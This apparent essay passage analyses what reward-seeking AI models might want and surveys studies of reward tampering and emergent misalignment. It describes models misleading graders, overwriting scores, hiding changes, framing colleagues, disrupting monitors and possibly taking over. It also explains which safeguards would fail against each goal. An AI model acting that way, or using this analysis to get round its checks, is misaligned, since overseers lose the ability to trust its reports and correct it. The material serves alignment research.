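|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Yes, unless it wants informed approval | Only if any grader's approval will do | No | No | Possibly, if a user counts as a grader |
| A high stored score | Yes | Yes | Only if it wants that record to be high regardless of its use | Only if this changes which score training uses | There is no score to raise |
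| Reinforcement | Yes | Yes, unless the other attempts pass too | No | Yes | There is no update to influence |
| No definite one of these | Yes on nearly every reading | Yes on most readings | No on most readings | Yes on one reading | No fact about what would satisfy it |

**Misleading the grader** is the only opportunity that serves all three kinds of model, since a deceived grader gives a favourable verdict, which leads to a high score and reinforcement. More accurate graders are therefore useful whichever reading is right. The exception is a model that seeks informed approval, which would help the developers make the grader more accurate instead of misleading it.

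A number-seeker that could alter its grader would be content to make it pass every attempt. An update-seeker would not, because the training software reinforces none of the attempts when they all get the same score. It would want the grader to favour its own attempt. An approval-seeker might not value a pass from a grader it had altered, because the pass would not reflect anyone else's approval.

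**Overwriting an unused score.** In the earlier example, Ann wanted whatever balance her bank would honour, while Ben wanted one particular entry to be high. Only a model like Ben would overwrite a score that it knew training would ignore. Developers could catch such a model by leaving an unused score within reach as a trap, but they wouldn't catch a model like Ann or one that wanted approval or reinforcement.

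An update-seeker could get what it wants by altering the update, without changing any verdict or score. A model like Ann might have a less direct reason to interfere, if it could make the training software use some other number that was already high. Protecting the stored scores wouldn't stop either model, so developers would also have to protect the training software.

Whether some safeguards work depends on what the model seeks. Securing the database removes a number-seeker's easiest opportunity to tamper but makes no difference to a model that seeks only approval. If developers freeze a model's weights and the model believes they have done so, an update-seeker no longer gains anything from a good verdict, though an approval-seeker still gets what it seeks.

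### When nothing is scored

After training, the model may write a median function for a customer when there is no grader, stored score or update. Højmark and colleagues warn that even a perfect grader wouldn't prevent a reward-seeking model from behaving badly where grading is absent or has no power over it. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* gives the example of a model that learns "the grader wants alignment and I want to please the grader". That model would behave well in training for a reason that might not apply to the customer's request.

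In his Redwood Research essay on fitness-seekers, Mallen distinguishes two ways such a model might respond. It might act as though it were in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't, or it might give its desire for reward less weight as training seems less likely. Suppose a model thinks there is a 1% chance that the customer's request is really a training task. The first kind of model works out what the grader would want if it were, and does that. The second kind acts almost entirely on its other motives, which could be kindness to the customer or something worse.

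Training gives some advantage to the first kind, because the second would sometimes relax during a real training task and lose reward. But Mallen thinks this advantage may be small. If the model becomes more confident in deployment that it has been deployed than it ever was during training, then training never penalised what it does at that level of confidence.

An approval-seeker can treat the customer as a new grader, which would give it a reason to make a buggy function look correct. A number-seeker might look for something that resembles a score, such as the results of the customer's own tests. An update-seeker would care whether the developer planned to train on the conversation later. If the developer had no such plan, the model's desire for updates would give it no reason to do anything.

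In his later essay on risk for Redwood Research, Mallen considers a model that has always sought high reward and then finds strong evidence that there is none. He says its behaviour is "quite underdetermined", and that what it would do may be unclear even to the model. More evidence might not settle the question, because there may be no answer to find. Mallen worries that the model would then reflect on its goals and adopt a more ambitious one, which it could pass to other copies through shared notes or memory.

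### What experiments have found

Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early experiment on tampering, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, beginning with tasks that rewarded flattery, and then gave it a chance to alter its own reward function. The model overwrote its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also tried to hide the change. Retraining the model not to game the earlier tasks made the tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

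Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They accept that simple gaming has led to direct tampering in experiments, but stress that the rates are low and that nobody has confirmed the effect in natural conditions. They grade the evidence on reward hacking "weakly plausible", which is a judgment about its quality and direction rather than a probability.

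Altering the reward function would get a model a high score and reinforcement, so Denison's result fits the stored-number and update readings. It fits the approval reading only if the model counts the altered function's output as approval. A general habit of taking shortcuts would also explain the result, even if the model had no desires about reward.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) made tampering much easier. They trained two small language models to answer questions and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. In one version, the grade a model gave itself was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward depended on an outside measure of quality.

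The difference was largest for summarising news articles. When the grade determined the reward, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed at about 0.05. A model that learned only from the outside measure reached a quality of about 0.20. The gap between grade and quality was about 0.92 when the grade determined the reward and 0.55 when it didn't, so overconfidence accounts for much of the gap and control of the reward for roughly another 0.37.

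Africa and Ting also prove that tampering is the best strategy for a reward maximiser in a simple case. If tampering always earns 1 and honest work never earns more than r on average, then:

value of tampering now − value of honest work now ≥ 1 − r

With r = 0.2, tampering is worth at least 0.8 more. The proof rests on the assumption, also made by Everitt and colleagues, that the agent wants the number it receives. The experiment doesn't favour any of the three readings, because a model that grades itself gives a favourable verdict, sets a high reward and causes reinforcement with the same few characters. Training would also have made high grades more common in a model that didn't know what they were for.

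MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found broader effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in real Anthropic coding environments where the cheats worked. According to the summary in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, the model went on to pretend to share its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious actors and commit sabotage.

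The sabotage could fit all three readings, because a model that expects its developers to detect its cheating has reason to obstruct them whether it wants approval, high scores or reinforcement. Cooperating with malicious actors is harder to explain this way, since it brought no obvious approval, score or reinforcement. Perhaps training changed the model's character more generally.

Three countermeasures worked: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model that the cheating is acceptable. Inoculation prompting is especially relevant to what a model wants because it shows that rewards alone don't determine what a model learns. When developers reward the same cheats with and without the instruction, the model learns different things.

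The effect is stronger in some models than in others. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models at the UK's AI Security Institute. In one version, they trained each model on about 70,000 invented documents about cheating before giving it coding tasks. Two Olmo models learned to cheat in both training runs, while two GPT-OSS models did not. The researchers then gave the Olmo models six tests of misbehaviour, including one where the model could frame a colleague and another where it could disrupt a monitor.

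| Training run | Average over six tests | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Olmo, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Smaller Olmo, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Larger Olmo, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Larger Olmo, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Disrupting a monitor is closest to interfering with a grader, but most of the misbehaviour is framing a colleague. Misbehaviour clearly increased in the larger Olmo. The increase was less certain in the smaller one, because a copy trained on the same tasks with no opportunity to cheat also began to misbehave slightly more. In another version, which combined the documents with hints in the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat, but its misbehaviour score fell.

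Even harmless cheating can spread. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on examples of it. The models then cheated in new ways and, in some cases, became misaligned more generally. None of these experiments gave a model a choice between approval, a stored score and an update, so they are much better evidence that cheating can spread than of what a cheating model seeks.

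### Does the choice of reading matter for safety?

Cotra and Cohen give reasons to think that the kind of reward a model seeks makes little difference in the end. A sufficiently capable approval-seeker could control what its graders believe, a number-seeker could seize the database, and an update-seeker could take over the training software. Each would then have reason to stop people from interfering and, Cohen argues, to keep securing its reward indefinitely. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would stop such an agent for long.

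Mallen accepts a version of this. He doubts that a desire for reward on one episode would directly motivate a model to take over the world, because people could easily satisfy such a modest desire. But during a chaotic period of AI development, a model might find it more reliable to take what it wants than to depend on people to provide it. He thinks there is a high risk that a model would take over if it could do so easily and still wanted something like reward.

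The opposing argument is about what happens before a model reaches that point, and it depends on several features of the goal.

The danger from a reward-seeking model depends partly on the length of the episode. A model that builds a single training environment and then receives its reward has little time to disempower anyone first, but one that regards its whole deployment as one episode has far more. Carlsmith says that a model which only wants reward on the episode might try to take over, especially if the episode is quite long. Developers could reduce the danger by giving models smaller tasks, though the models might then work together less well. This safeguard depends more on the period over which the model wants reward than on whether it wants approval, a number or an update.

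How the model interprets its goal also matters. Mallen describes a model that thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but has come to believe that users want whatever gets rewarded. In training, it would act much like an ordinary reward-seeker. But it might stop cheating if someone convinced it that the user didn't want it to cheat, whereas a number-seeker would have no reason to care. He also describes a model that above all wants its work to look good, so that its developers never notice anything they would want to fix. This goal is close to wanting approval as given, and it would make the model's misbehaviour hard to detect.

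The readings also imply different risks from outsiders. Mallen worries that an attacker could win a model's help by promising it reward. A number-seeker might be tempted by an attacker who could write to the score database, but an update-seeker would look for one who could change its weights. Neither ability would appeal to an approval-seeker, though it might respond to an attacker it had come to accept as a grader.

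Both sides could be right, but about models of different abilities. The more a model can do, the less it matters which link it wants to control, because it may be able to control them all. For a model that can reach only one file or mislead only one reviewer, which link it wants determines whether it has any reason to tamper. Even at that level, all three kinds of model have reason to produce something that merely looks good when the work is hard to check, as in AI safety research. Mallen considers this one of the main near-term dangers.

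### Planning for a goal with no definite content

If there is a fact about which of the three links a model wants but developers don't know it, they can assign a probability to each possibility and look for evidence. If there is no such fact, there is no correct answer to assign probabilities to, but developers can still estimate how often the model will take particular actions in particular circumstances.

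Suppose that in tests a model overwrites its score in 30% of tasks whose prompts mention a reward and 2% of the rest. If it then does 1,000 tasks and 100 of their prompts mention a reward, developers should expect about 30 + 18 = 48 cases of tampering. Changing the wording of the prompts could alter that figure considerably, so a test with one kind of prompt would be a poor guide to the model's behavior with others. A model with a definite desire for a high score should behave more consistently wherever it has the same opportunity to tamper.

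The pattern of failures would differ too. If every copy of a model wanted a high score, many might tamper the same day they found an opportunity. Copies with an indeterminate goal would be more likely to fail in scattered cases, which would give developers earlier warnings. But a shared prompt or a persuasive message from one copy could still cause them all to fail in the same way.

One approach is to protect every link, whatever the model wants. AI control researchers already design safeguards meant to work even in the worst case, where a model is trying to defeat them. Mallen notes that these safeguards also work against models with less dangerous goals, but he expects them to become unreliable with very capable models.

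Developers could also make the links diverge less often by using accurate graders, keeping records secure and correcting faults promptly. Honest work would then satisfy every reading more often. This wouldn't help in deployment, where the links are absent.

A more ambitious approach is to give the model a definite goal that causes fewer problems. Rewards can't make a model prefer approval to the score that training uses, so developers would have to rely on something else, such as what the model reads about itself and its training. Mallen suggests shaping a model's character so that it relates to any desire for reward in a stable and predictable way, and being honest with it about what its developers reward. If that worked, the model would already have a settled goal the first time its work went unscored.
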